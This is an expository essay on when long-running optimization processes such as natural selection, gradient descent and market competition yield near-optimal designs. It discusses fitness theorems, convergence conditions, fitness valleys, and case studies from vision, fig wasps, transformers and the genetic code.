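# When long optimization implies near-optimality and when it does not

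## The inference from long selection to near-optimality

An optimization process repeatedly favours some designs over others according to a score. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, neural network training favours settings that produce fewer errors, and market competition favours firms that make money. When such a process has run for a long time, people often conclude that its product must be near-optimal, meaning that its score is close to the best attainable. This conclusion depends on what the score is and which alternatives count, but people who draw it often state neither.

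*Adaptation* recalls that Darwin counted the eye among his "organs of extreme perfection", and a biologist who finds a puzzling feature in the retina may well suspect an undiscovered function before a mistake. Likewise, if a colleague offers to improve an image classifier by editing a few of its numbers by hand, an engineer who has trained it for a million steps reasons that training would probably have made those edits already if they lowered the error. And a shopper who thinks a forty-year-old supermarket chain wastes money on loyalty cards may reflect that a chain that wasted so much money would have lost out to its rivals long ago.

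All of these people judge the design by its history rather than by inspecting it and measuring how good it is, so they can make the inference even about things that nobody understands well. Eliezer Yudkowsky extends it to artificial agents in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. He argues that strong enough optimization would remove any inconsistency in an agent's behaviour that made it perform worse and that humans could foresee.

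### How the three processes produce improvement

Natural selection needs heritable variation that affects how many offspring organisms leave. Mutation supplies this variation by making offspring slightly different from their parents. Suppose carriers of a variant leave 1 + s offspring for every one that a non-carrier leaves. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, until almost the whole population carries the variant. The next mutation arises in this improved population, so small gains accumulate without foresight.

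A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which researchers write together as one long vector θ. The loss L is the error score that training lowers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this by repeating one update:

θ ← θ − η∇L

The gradient ∇L lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss falls by about η times the squared length of the gradient, so it falls whenever the gradient is not zero. The method is called "stochastic" because the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch, since computing it over all the data would be slow. A single step can therefore raise the loss on the data as a whole.

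The classic account for markets is the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 paper *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. According to *Cultural evolution and constitutional public choice*, Alchian replaced the perfectly calculating firm with one that adapts, imitates, experiments, pursues goals and sometimes gets lucky. Resources are too scarce for every strategy to survive, and relative performance determines which ones do. Profitable firms can expand, while firms that keep losing money shrink or close. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, stress that on Alchian's view firms cannot operate as rational profit maximizers, though economists may still model the survivors that way. This approach is now better known from Milton Friedman's "as if" argument.

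The three processes search in very different ways. Selection tests variants that arise at random, whereas a gradient gives a direction for all parameters at once. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) compared the two using a simplified evolutionary algorithm that perturbs the parameters at random and keeps a perturbation only if the score improves. They proved that, on a smooth landscape, the best perturbation found at each step converges to the step SGD would take as the steps shrink and the number of perturbations tried per step goes to infinity.

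They do so at wildly different cost. Among n parameters, the chance that a random direction lies within an angle α of the gradient is, in the formula that Kucharavy and colleagues use,

½ I((n − 1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²α,

where I is the normalized incomplete beta function. For an angle of 45 degrees this comes to one in four when there are two parameters. With a hundred parameters it is below one in 10¹⁶, and large networks have billions. A random step need not lie close to the gradient to help, since about half of all very small steps improve the score at least slightly, but with so many parameters nearly all of those gains are tiny.

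Firms can also imitate each other and plan ahead. A failing restaurant can copy the menu next door, although a firm that copies a lucky rival may copy its mistakes too. A drug company can plan to lose money for ten years on a product that may become profitable in the eleventh. Natural selection cannot do this because, as Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) explain in *Sex and Death*, it cannot favor a harmful trait for the sake of later benefits. SGD cannot plan ahead either, although the engineers who run it can, and they can start again with a different network.

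### Four meanings of "near-optimal"

The most demanding meaning of near-optimality is closeness to the global optimum, the best of all alternatives. Whether a trait meets this standard depends heavily on what "all" includes. In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, the philosopher of biology Rose Novick (2026) separates the question of why a trait evolved instead of other available variants from the question of why it evolved instead of variants that were not available. Novick argues that selection can explain the first, but that the second covers designs that never appeared and designs that the organism's development could not generate, which a model of selection among available variants excludes.

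A local optimum is a design that no single small change improves. Calling a design locally optimal is a much weaker claim than calling it near-optimal, since a large combination of changes might still raise its score far higher.

Someone may also mean that a design is the best under given constraints, which are limits on what designs are possible or what designs the process can produce. Tooth enamel might be the best covering that living cells can make and still be inferior to diamond. Confusingly, "locally optimal" has a similar meaning in the debate over how much of biology natural selection explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* calls a trait locally optimal if it is superior to any alternative that would not require "redefining" the organism, however many small changes away that alternative is.

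The last meaning depends on an observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Share prices are the standard example. A large American company's share price may be badly wrong today, but someone who claims to reliably foresee 10% moves over the coming month is almost certainly mistaken. Likewise, an ordinary chess player who sees a strong program make a strange move should conclude that the move is good, or that the move they expected was worse than it looked.

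Something can be efficient in this sense and still score poorly. A beginner cannot find the errors of a middling chess player, who is still far from optimal. A design may also reach 99% of the best attainable score and be inefficient, because an observer can point to exactly where it lost the other 1%.

Firms mostly fail the observer test. A company's share price often jumps when it corrects a mistake that many investors had recognised for years, such as keeping a bad chief executive. Arbital explains that such mistakes last because investors have no way to profit from correcting them. By contrast, an investor who spots a predictable error in a share price can profit by trading on it, and the trade moves the price towards the right value. So the shopper's argument about loyalty cards is weaker than the same argument about a share price, even though both rely on competition.

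### The hidden premises

The inference is that the present design is near-optimal because a process has favoured higher scores for a long time. Five further premises have to hold for this to follow.

1. The trait affected the score. Selection cannot refine a feature that makes no difference to reproduction, and SGD leaves a parameter where it is if changing it would not change the loss. Even many biologists who credit selection with nearly all visible traits concede, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it has little influence on important aspects of how DNA and protein sequences evolve.
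2. Better variants could be reached. The process had to be able to produce them from what already existed, and the intermediate stages had to survive.
3. Their advantage exceeded the noise. Kucharavy and colleagues give the example of deer with a new mutation that helps them digest grass: a forest fire can kill them all, and the improvement disappears by chance. Batch sampling in SGD and plain luck in business blur small advantages in a similar way.
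4. There was enough time. A mutation with a 0.1% advantage needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, by the figures that Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give. For humans that is some 230,000 years. With a 10% advantage, 92 generations are enough. (The ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to grow about ten-thousandfold, which takes roughly 9.2/s generations when s is small.)
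5. The target stayed put. If the environment, the data or the customers changed, the design may fit conditions that no longer exist.

The premises are easiest to check for one proposed change at a time. Suppose somebody claims that a variant would score higher. If it would, and if all five premises held for it, the process should already have adopted it. Since it has not, either the variant is no better or at least one premise is false, and whoever proposes the variant should be able to say which premise that is.

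### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this reasoning into a test for proposals to enhance human beings, meaning to improve some part of the body or mind beyond its normal healthy state or to add a new capacity. Their test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, is to ask, if the proposed change would be an enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They compare evolution to a superb engineer whose work amateurs should hesitate to alter, though amateurs might succeed where the comparison fails. They allow three kinds of answer to the challenge.

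One reason an evolved trait may no longer be near-optimal is that the tradeoffs have changed since it evolved. The brain makes up 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce but is a light one for people with plenty to eat. A treatment that increased mental energy but burned more calories could therefore be beneficial now, even though evolution did not produce the same effect. The case for drugs that reduce the need for sleep is weaker, because sleep has functions besides saving energy, and researchers understand them too poorly to say that this tradeoff has changed.

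Another answer is value discordance, meaning that what people want can differ from what increased our ancestors' reproduction. Contraception is the obvious example. But someone who uses this answer to defend a memory pill has to explain how better memory would have reduced fitness, because an unidentified drawback could turn out to be a serious side effect. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, mentions laboratory mice that scientists had engineered for better memory and that were also more sensitive to pain.

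The remaining kind of answer, evolutionary restrictions, covers traits that would have raised fitness but did not evolve. Biochemistry cannot produce some of them. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes, so diamond teeth have not evolved. Other traits could evolve only by passing through a worse design. The human appendix, for example, may persist because a smaller one is more prone to infection. Still others have not had time to spread. Selection for digesting milk in adulthood began only in the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, and Bostrom and colleagues put the share of adults who can do it at 35%. Anyone who argues that evolution could not produce a trait has to show that it lacked every route to the trait, including those the engineer does not plan to take.

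Restrictions are cases where the second or fourth premise fails, and changed tradeoffs are cases where the fifth fails. Value discordance can occur even when all five premises hold, because they only support a conclusion about the score that the process itself favoured. Bostrom and Sandberg divide restrictions into inability, entrapment in a local optimum and lag, which leaves no separate category for improvements too small to stand out from chance.

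Let m be the probability that the optimization process would have missed a variant that is better. A variant that is not better would almost certainly be absent anyway, so by Bayes' rule, learning that the variant is absent multiplies the odds that it is better by roughly m. Someone who starts at even odds and thinks that selection misses one better variant in twenty ends at odds of 1 to 20 that the variant is better. A specific reason why selection would have missed this variant moves m towards 1, and its absence is then almost no evidence against it. Value discordance has the same effect if "better" means better by human standards, because selection would have removed the variant however much people like it. For a proposal to change a trained network's architecture, m is also close to 1, because SGD only adjusts the parameters within a fixed architecture.

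The inference therefore creates a presumption that one good reason can defeat, though defeating it does not show that the proposal will work. Bostrom and Sandberg offer the challenge as a complement to clinical trials. Where nobody has a plausible idea why a trait is as it is, they advise great caution but do not rule out trying to change it.

Powell and Buchanan objected in 2011 that the heuristic relies on a false belief that evolution is optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that it is meant to find the ways in which evolution is not optimal, and that someone who overrates evolution will raise too many alarms, so a proposal that still passes deserves more confidence. That seems right as far as it goes, but false alarms also keep people from pursuing useful treatments.

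The strength of the presumption should depend on how often selection alone explains a trait, and biologists have little systematic evidence on that. In the 1990s, Orzack and Sober proposed a test that compares a selection-only model with one that adds drift and constraints, to see whether the simpler model already predicts the trait accurately and equally well for all individuals in a population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their extensive search of the literature found only four analyses with the measurements this test requires.

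## Conditions under which selection reaches the best design

### One gene with constant fitnesses

Under some conditions, it is possible to prove that selection ends at the best available design. In the simplest case, a population consists of several types that copy themselves, each with a constant fitness, which here means its growth rate. Let pᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ the fitness of that type, and f̄ the mean fitness, which is the sum of all the pᵢfᵢ. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the mean and shrinks if it is below:

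dpᵢ/dt = (fᵢ − f̄)pᵢ

Since the fitnesses are constant, mean fitness can change only because the shares change. Its rate of change is therefore the sum of fᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)pᵢ. Subtracting the sum of f̄(fᵢ − f̄)pᵢ, which is zero, leaves the sum of (fᵢ − f̄)²pᵢ, and this is the variance in fitness:

df̄/dt = Var(f)

This short proof appears in Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it keeps rising while types with different fitnesses remain. Eventually the fittest type makes up almost the whole population. (Under suitable conditions, wealth in a market shifts towards traders with correct beliefs in much the same way.)

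Suppose there are two types, and one has a 1% advantage. If p is its share, the variance is 0.01² × p(1 − p). When the better type is one in a million, mean fitness rises by only about 10⁻¹⁰ per generation. When it makes up half the population, the rise is 250,000 times as fast. The time it takes to go from a share p₀ to a share pₜ is

t = (1/s) ln[pₜ(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − pₜ))],

where s is the advantage. Geneticists also use this formula backwards, to estimate s from the frequencies they observe, as in *Prioritizing natural-selection signals from the deep-sequencing genomic data suggests multi-variant adaptation*, a study of Tibetan highlanders. To go from one in a million to all but one in a million, the ratio of the better type to the other has to grow by a factor of 10¹². The natural logarithm of 10¹² is 27.6, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 2,800 generations. Starting ten times rarer would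 add only 230 generations. All of this assumes a population so large that chance plays no part.

In sexual species, offspring inherit a new mixture of their parents' genes, so the proof needs further conditions. According to Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, mean fitness still rises to a maximum for a single gene if mating is random, the variants affect only survival, and fitness does not depend on how common each variant is. But even at that maximum, most individuals may have an inferior design. For example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, while people with two copies develop sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two. Mean fitness is highest, at 0.91, when one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle-cell variant, and selection keeps the variant at that frequency. Only a fifth of people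 then have the best combination, which is one copy, and if everyone had it, half of their children would not.

With more than one gene, selection may not even raise mean fitness. In 1964, Patrick Moran constructed a two-gene model in which selection lowers mean fitness and the population settles far from any maximum. This is partly due to epistasis, where the effect of one genetic change depends on which others are present. A variant that helped a parent can harm offspring that carry it in a different combination.

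### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. The theorem looks like the result above without its restrictions. Fisher denied that it meant populations always climb towards higher mean fitness, though many biologists read it that way for decades. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, recalls Fisher insisting in 1941 that he had never written about how mean fitness evolves.

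The theorem concerns only part of the change. Fisher gave each gene variant an average effect, chosen so that adding up the effects of all the variants an organism carries predicts its fitness as accurately as possible. The variance of these predictions is the additive genetic variance. If b lists the average effects (and a baseline) and p lists the frequencies of the variants, mean fitness is b·p, and between two generations it changes by

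Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb,

where p′ is the list of frequencies in the second generation. Fisher's theorem is that the first term equals the additive genetic variance divided by mean fitness, so it is never negative. The second term can have either sign.

A plant variant that makes its carriers taller can spread even as it lowers the population's mean fitness. In a hypothetical case, carriers always have a fitness 0.01 higher than other plants, but as the variant spreads, their shade gradually lowers the fitness of all plants by a total of 0.05. Once every plant carries the variant, mean fitness has fallen from 1 to 0.96 (1 + 0.01 − 0.05). Selection drives the entire decline, and the variant takes over about as fast as a harmless one with the same advantage would.

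The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, applies to any measurable trait z:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here w is an individual's number of offspring relative to the average, and Δz is how much its offspring differ from it in the trait. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term covers everything that makes offspring unlike their parents. Average height can fall even if taller plants leave more seeds, for instance because the soil is getting poorer. The equation follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance, so it holds whether mean fitness is rising or falling. It therefore does not imply that anything reaches a maximum without further assumptions about how fitness and inheritance work.

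Biologists still disagree about what Fisher's theorem implies. *The purpose of adaptation* treats it as the formal basis for the view that organisms appear designed to maximize their fitness, though not necessarily perfectly. Birch replies that average effects often depend on gene frequencies, so selection changes them too, and the first term does not include all of its effect. This objection seems decisive in the plant example. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

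One such principle is Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory". Genetic details can hold a population at an inferior design for a while, as a streetcar stops along its route, until a new mutation lets it move on. At the final stop, no individual could do better by changing its design, given what the others do. The population gets there only if the right mutations arise and selection pressures stay the same for long enough. Mean fitness may still be low at the final stop, as the tall plants illustrate.

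### Guarantees for gradient descent

The strongest guarantees for gradient descent assume that the gradient is exact and that moving the parameters by a distance d changes it by at most Kd, where K limits how sharply the loss curves. The learning rate can then be 1/K.

A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as in a bowl. A convex loss has no local minimum worse than its global minimum. After k steps, the loss L exceeds its minimum L* by at most KD²/(2k), where D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. Halving this bound takes twice as many steps.

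Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published a condition in 1963 that gives a much faster rate and does not require convexity. This Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is that, for some positive number μ and at every setting of the parameters,

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*).

In words, the gradient must be steep wherever the loss is far above its minimum. A step with learning rate 1/K lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/2K, and by the PL condition this is at least μ/K times the remaining excess. After k steps, then,

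L − L* ≤ (1 − μ/K)ᵏ × (the excess at the start).

If μ/K is 0.01, every step removes at least 1% of the excess, and about 1,400 steps reduce it a millionfold. *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2022) proved that for smooth losses the condition is also necessary for this geometric rate.

The condition is strict because it lets the gradient vanish only where the loss is at its global minimum. This rules out inferior local minima and flat ledges where the search could stop. It still allows several equally good minima and some waviness. For example, the function x² + 3 sin²x is not convex, but its slope is zero only at its minimum.

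Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, review criticisms of the condition since their 2016 paper made it popular. It is hard to verify, and the sum of two functions that meet it may not meet it. μ can also be tiny. Fitting a straight line by least squares always meets the condition, but if two inputs are nearly duplicates, μ may be so close to zero that the guarantee is useless in practice. If μ/K is one in a million, the millionfold reduction could take 14 million steps.

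Standard neural networks cannot meet the condition everywhere, because their loss has points with zero gradient that are not global minima. A local version can hold in part of the parameter space, especially in networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their data. Karimi and colleagues note that SGD still converges at the geometric rate if the gradient noise fades away near the solution.

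### Photon detection in the eye

Proofs like these apply to simplified processes. Researchers can tell whether a real process came close to the optimum only when they can calculate the best attainable score and measure the score it achieved.

Light arrives in photons, so no detector can respond to less than one. Rods, the cells the eye uses in dim light, reach this limit. A dark-adapted rod gives a detectable electrical response to a single absorbed photon, whereas a cone, which works in daylight, needs hundreds. Rods also give false signals. Bocchero and Pahlberg (2023), in *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*, recorded ten mouse rods in complete darkness for a total of 5,052 seconds and counted 68 events that looked like responses to a photon, or about one every 75 seconds per rod. In mice with half the usual amount of rhodopsin, the light-absorbing pigment,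 the rate was about half as high, but the rods were also only about half as sensitive to light, so less pigment would not simply make a better rod.

Whether a person can see one photon is less clear. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues asked three men which of two moments had contained a flash. In the 2,420 trials where the equipment had sent exactly one photon, the men were right 51.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When they were most confident, they were right 60% of the time.

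Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, doubt this result. They report that people performed no better than chance in a nearly identical experiment with more trials. They also gave five people two tasks: to detect a dim flash in darkness and to tell which of two dim flashes was brighter. The number of photons varies randomly between flashes of the same strength, so physics sets a minimum error rate even for a perfect observer. The participants came close to this limit when they compared flashes but were far from it when they detected them. Recordings from the primate retina showed the same pattern in the cells that signal increases in light. The likely reason is that the retina passes a signal to these cells only when two or more photon responses coincide within a pool of about 2,000 rods, which removes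 most false signals but also discards real single photons.

The rod is near-optimal at responding to an absorbed photon, and human vision is near-optimal at comparing dim flashes. But someone who took single-photon detection as the objective would conclude that human vision falls well short of optimal.

### Sex ratios in fig wasps

Female fig wasps crawl into a fig to lay their eggs, and their sons usually mate only with females that grew up in the same fig. If a mother is alone there, extra sons merely compete with their brothers, so she should lay just enough of them to fertilize her daughters and chew an exit through the fig. If other mothers are present, her sons can also mate with their daughters, and she should lay more. The biologist W. D. Hamilton calculated the share of sons that no other strategy can beat when n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs:

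r* = (n − 1)/n × 1/2 × (1 + F)/(1 + 2F),

where F measures inbreeding. With two mothers and F = 0.2, the answer is 3/14, or about 21% sons.

Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared a version of this formula with 36 data sets from 25 species. The share of sons nearly always rose with the number of mothers, as predicted. On average, it was 0.015 too low in figs with two mothers and 0.043 too low in figs with three. In their worked example with two mothers, a mother who lays three too few sons among 210 eggs, an error of about 0.014, loses only about 0.1% of her fitness. By that standard, the average share for two mothers is very close to optimal.

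Greeff and Kjellberg nevertheless think that biologists have exaggerated the fit between predicted and observed sex ratios. The average can be right even when individual mothers' sex ratios are far too high or too low, and sex ratios vary more than chance alone would produce. Greeff and Kjellberg argue that fig wasp populations should be large enough for selection to remove even strategies that reduce fitness by 0.01%, at least in a constant environment.

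The wasps may also reach these ratios by a very simple rule. Mothers lay sons first, so when crowding leaves each with fewer eggs to lay, the share of sons rises without any adjustment. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, killed mothers of five species after one hour of egg-laying and found that 66–70% of their offspring were male, compared with 14–21% for mothers that lived out their lives. Laying sons first cannot be the whole explanation in every species, since Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 in which mothers also lay more sons when they share a fig. But selection could still produce much of the benefit of Hamilton's formula through a rule that doesn't require mothers to count rivals.

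### Networks that approach optimal prediction

Researchers can give a neural network a prediction problem whose best possible solution they know. They choose a family of random processes, train the network on sequences from many members of the family, and test it on new ones. The best predictor starts with the correct probability of each process and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as more data arrive. No other predictor with the same information has a lower expected loss. By 2022, researchers had found that networks trained this way learn to predict much as this Bayesian predictor does.

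In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how close transformers, the type of network behind most language models, come to this optimum. They trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. On coins from the first group, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

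A harder problem combined two independent processes into one sequence, using a code that changed every time. After 1,024 symbols, transformers with two layers still lost about 0.14 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that knew the true probabilities, slightly worse than the 0.124 lost by a Bayesian predictor that ignores the hidden structure. Transformers with eight layers and more training lost 0.040, close to the optimal 0.038.

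The transformer also matched the Bayesian predictor where that predictor does badly. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols in a way that never occurred in training, they calculated that the Bayesian predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol, and the transformer lost 2.309. The transformer's predictions were near-optimal for the training problems but bad on the scrambled symbols, as the optimal predictor's would be.

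*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) found the same dependence on training in networks that predict numbers from examples and a description of the task. When the descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the networks benefited from them nearly as much as the Bayesian predictor did. Even in the worst case, a description helped the network as much as 14.3 examples would, compared with 16.1 for the Bayesian predictor. Networks trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time still discounted them when tested with descriptions that were always right, and got only 60% of the attainable benefit.

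The training problems also have to be varied enough. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), networks trained on few tasks predicted as though no other tasks existed, but moved towards the general solution as the number of training tasks grew.

### What the successes have in common

In all three cases the problem has few dimensions. A sex ratio is a single number, and so is the weakest light a rod responds to. A transformer has many parameters, but the best prediction for a coin depends only on how many heads and tails have come up. The small networks fell short of the optimum where the relevant quantities were harder to extract, as with the changing code.

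Selection was also strong, at least for the main features. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a population where mothers lay equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother that lays 10% sons has 80% higher fitness. Adjusting the ratio precisely to the number of rivals adds much less, and in species where figs with three mothers are rare, a mother's behaviour in such figs seldom affects her fitness. Weaker selection probably helps explain why the fit is worse there, although biased death rates among larvae and mistakes in counting mothers could also contribute.

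The target also stayed steady. The physics of light has not changed since eyes evolved, and the networks trained on millions of problems from one fixed source. Conditions in figs are less constant. The number of mothers and the degree of inbreeding vary between seasons and places, so Greeff and Kjellberg expect sex ratios to vary too.

Finally, researchers could calculate the optimum from theory, independently of the design. Selection can work without this calculation, but researchers need it to tell a near-optimal design from one that is merely good. Nobody can calculate the best possible design for a liver, for example, so the confirmed successes come mostly from simple problems. Selection probably also solves these problems best, so their success rate is a poor guide to how close to optimal a complicated organ or a large language model is.

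## Local optima

A process that accepts only improvements stops at the first local optimum it reaches, even if a much better design is only two changes away. Biologists describe such problems with a fitness landscape, which consists of all possible designs, a score for each, and a rule for which designs are one step apart. If we picture the score as height, a local optimum is a peak, and a population that only climbs may end up on a low one.

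### Two mutations that only help together

Suppose every organism in a population carries variant a of one gene and variant b of another, and has a fitness of 1.00. Mutations can turn a into A and b into B. Either mutation alone lowers fitness to 0.98, but both together raise it to 1.05. Selection removes organisms with only one mutation, so the population stays at ab, although AB is 5% better. The less fit combinations in between, Ab and aB, form a fitness valley.

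Two mutations show sign epistasis when one of them raises fitness or lowers it depending on whether the other is present. If this is true of both mutations, they show reciprocal sign epistasis. In the example, A lowers fitness by 0.02 without B but raises it by 0.07 with B, and the same holds for B with respect to A. If Ab had a fitness of 1.02 instead, only B's effect would change sign, and the population could climb from ab through Ab to AB.

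*Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes a simple way for harmful mutations to cancel out. If a protein's activity is already at the best level, a mutation that raises it and a mutation that lowers it are each harmful alone, but an organism with both may still have the best level.

A landscape with several peaks must contain at least one pair of mutations with reciprocal sign epistasis. But such a pair does not guarantee several peaks, as Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) point out in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*. A third mutation might make one of the pair beneficial without the other, opening a route around the valley. Finding a valley between two designs therefore does not show that the population is stuck.

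### How long a population waits to cross a valley

A large population can cross a valley even though most of its members never enter it. Single mutants keep appearing, and one of them may have a descendant with the second mutation before its line dies out. Geneticists call this stochastic tunneling. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2014) gives formulas for asexual organisms with one copy of each gene. The calculation for a million such organisms with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per gene has four steps.

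1. A new single mutant appears about once every 50 generations, since either gene can mutate first.
2. Its line shrinks by 2% per generation on average, so it contains about 50 organisms in total before it dies out.
3. Each of these has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the double mutant.
4. A double mutant has about a 10% chance (twice its advantage) of not dying out by bad luck while it is still rare.

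Multiplying these gives a chance of 10⁻⁹ per generation, or a wait of about a billion generations. In general, the wait is about

δ/(4Nμ²s),

where N is the population size, μ the mutation rate, δ the disadvantage of the single mutants and s the advantage of the double mutant. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, use a slightly different model of reproduction, which doubles the wait. By comparison, a single mutation with a 5% advantage would appear and escape early extinction within about 1,000 generations.

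The wait shrinks in proportion to population size, at least in large populations. Very small populations can cross in a different way. Genetic drift, the random change in how common variants are, can spread a harmful mutation to every member. According to *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019), this happens when the population size times the loss of fitness is around one, which here means about 50 organisms. Ochs and Desai's formulas give these waits for the example:

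| Population size | Approximate wait in generations |
|---|---|
| 50 | 200 million |
| 400 | 2 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 |

Shallower valleys also take less time to cross. If the single mutants were exactly as fit as the original, crossing would take a population of a million only about 1.1 million generations. Crossing is therefore most plausible in huge populations and where the intermediate designs are nearly harmless. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* gives cancers, microbes and pandemic viruses as cases where a second mutation makes up for a harmful first one.

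Before a population reaches AB, it may acquire another mutation that raises fitness immediately but puts AB out of reach. If that mutation adds 1% to fitness, a population of a million has only about a six-in-a-million chance of reaching AB first, by Ochs and Desai's formulas. They found that populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take such immediate gains.

Sex can make the valley practically impossible to cross. If a rare AB organism mates with an ab organism and the genes are on different chromosomes, half the offspring inherit only one of the mutations. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) found that when genes mix this freely and single mutants are clearly harmful, the wait grows exponentially with population size, with an exponent of roughly Nδ²/s. For a million organisms in the example, the exponent is about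 8,000, so the population would effectively never cross. Occasional mixing can shorten the wait, because it brings together an A and a B that arose in different organisms.

Dividing a population into small groups can also help it escape a local optimum. A harmful mutation can spread through one group by drift, a second mutation can then produce a better design, and migrants can carry that design to the other groups. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, showed that subdivision speeds up the escape significantly only if the groups are small enough for the harmful mutation to spread by drift. Migration must be rare enough for the groups to evolve almost independently, but frequent enough to spread the better design.

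### Landscapes with many peaks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows how interactions between genes create multiple peaks. A design has N genes, each with two variants (N no longer means population size). Each gene contributes a random number between 0 and 1, which depends on its own variant and those of K other genes. The design's score is the average of these contributions. When K = 0, each gene's best variant doesn't depend on the other genes, so there is only one peak.

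In the fully rugged case, K = N − 1, changing any gene redraws every contribution, so neighbouring designs have unrelated scores. A design is a peak if it beats its N neighbours. Since all N + 1 scores are independent draws, the chance of this is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of peaks is

2^N/(N + 1).

With 20 genes this is about 50,000, and with 100 genes it is about 10²⁸.

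Most of these peaks are far from optimal. If the random contributions are evenly distributed and there are 100 genes, a random design scores 0.50 on average, a peak about 0.57, and the best design about 0.81. A population on an average peak has therefore made only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

Real landscapes are less random than this, and a landscape with many peaks can still have good routes to the high ones. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* reports this combination for TetR, a bacterial protein that controls gene activity. Nobody knows which kind of landscape is typical in nature, so Kauffman's count shows only how bad the problem could be.

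### The genetic code

Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acids. Each codon, a group of three letters in a gene, specifies an amino acid or the end of the protein. The genetic code matches the 64 codons to these meanings, and nearly all organisms share it. Cells sometimes misread a codon, but the mistake often produces the same amino acid or a chemically similar one.

*The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (Freeland and Hurst, 1998) compared the real code with a million random ones. After allowing for some misreadings being more common than others, it found only one random code that limited the effects of errors better. The result is strong evidence that the code is not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the code is near-optimal. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle the 20 amino acids among their existing groups of codons. If one in a million of these is better than the real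 code, there are about 2.4 trillion better codes.

A simple search easily finds codes better than the real genetic code. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, started from 300 random codes and repeatedly made whichever swap of amino acids most reduced the harm from errors, until no swap helped. Depending on how they measured chemical similarity, 81% or 94% of the resulting codes were better than the real one. Making 9 or 11 successive swaps improved the real code too, but 40–50% of the optimized random codes were still better than the improved version. Attie, Sulkow and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem*, used a different search method, and 89% of the codes they optimized for one chemical property beat the real code on that property.

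If error tolerance is the only score, the real genetic code is not even at a local optimum. It probably persists because changing it harms the organism. Once a cell has thousands of genes, giving a codon a new meaning alters every protein whose gene contains that codon, which is why Francis Crick called the code a "frozen accident". When the score is the fitness of the whole cell, almost any single change to the code lowers the score, although a cell with a better code and all its genes rewritten to match might do better.

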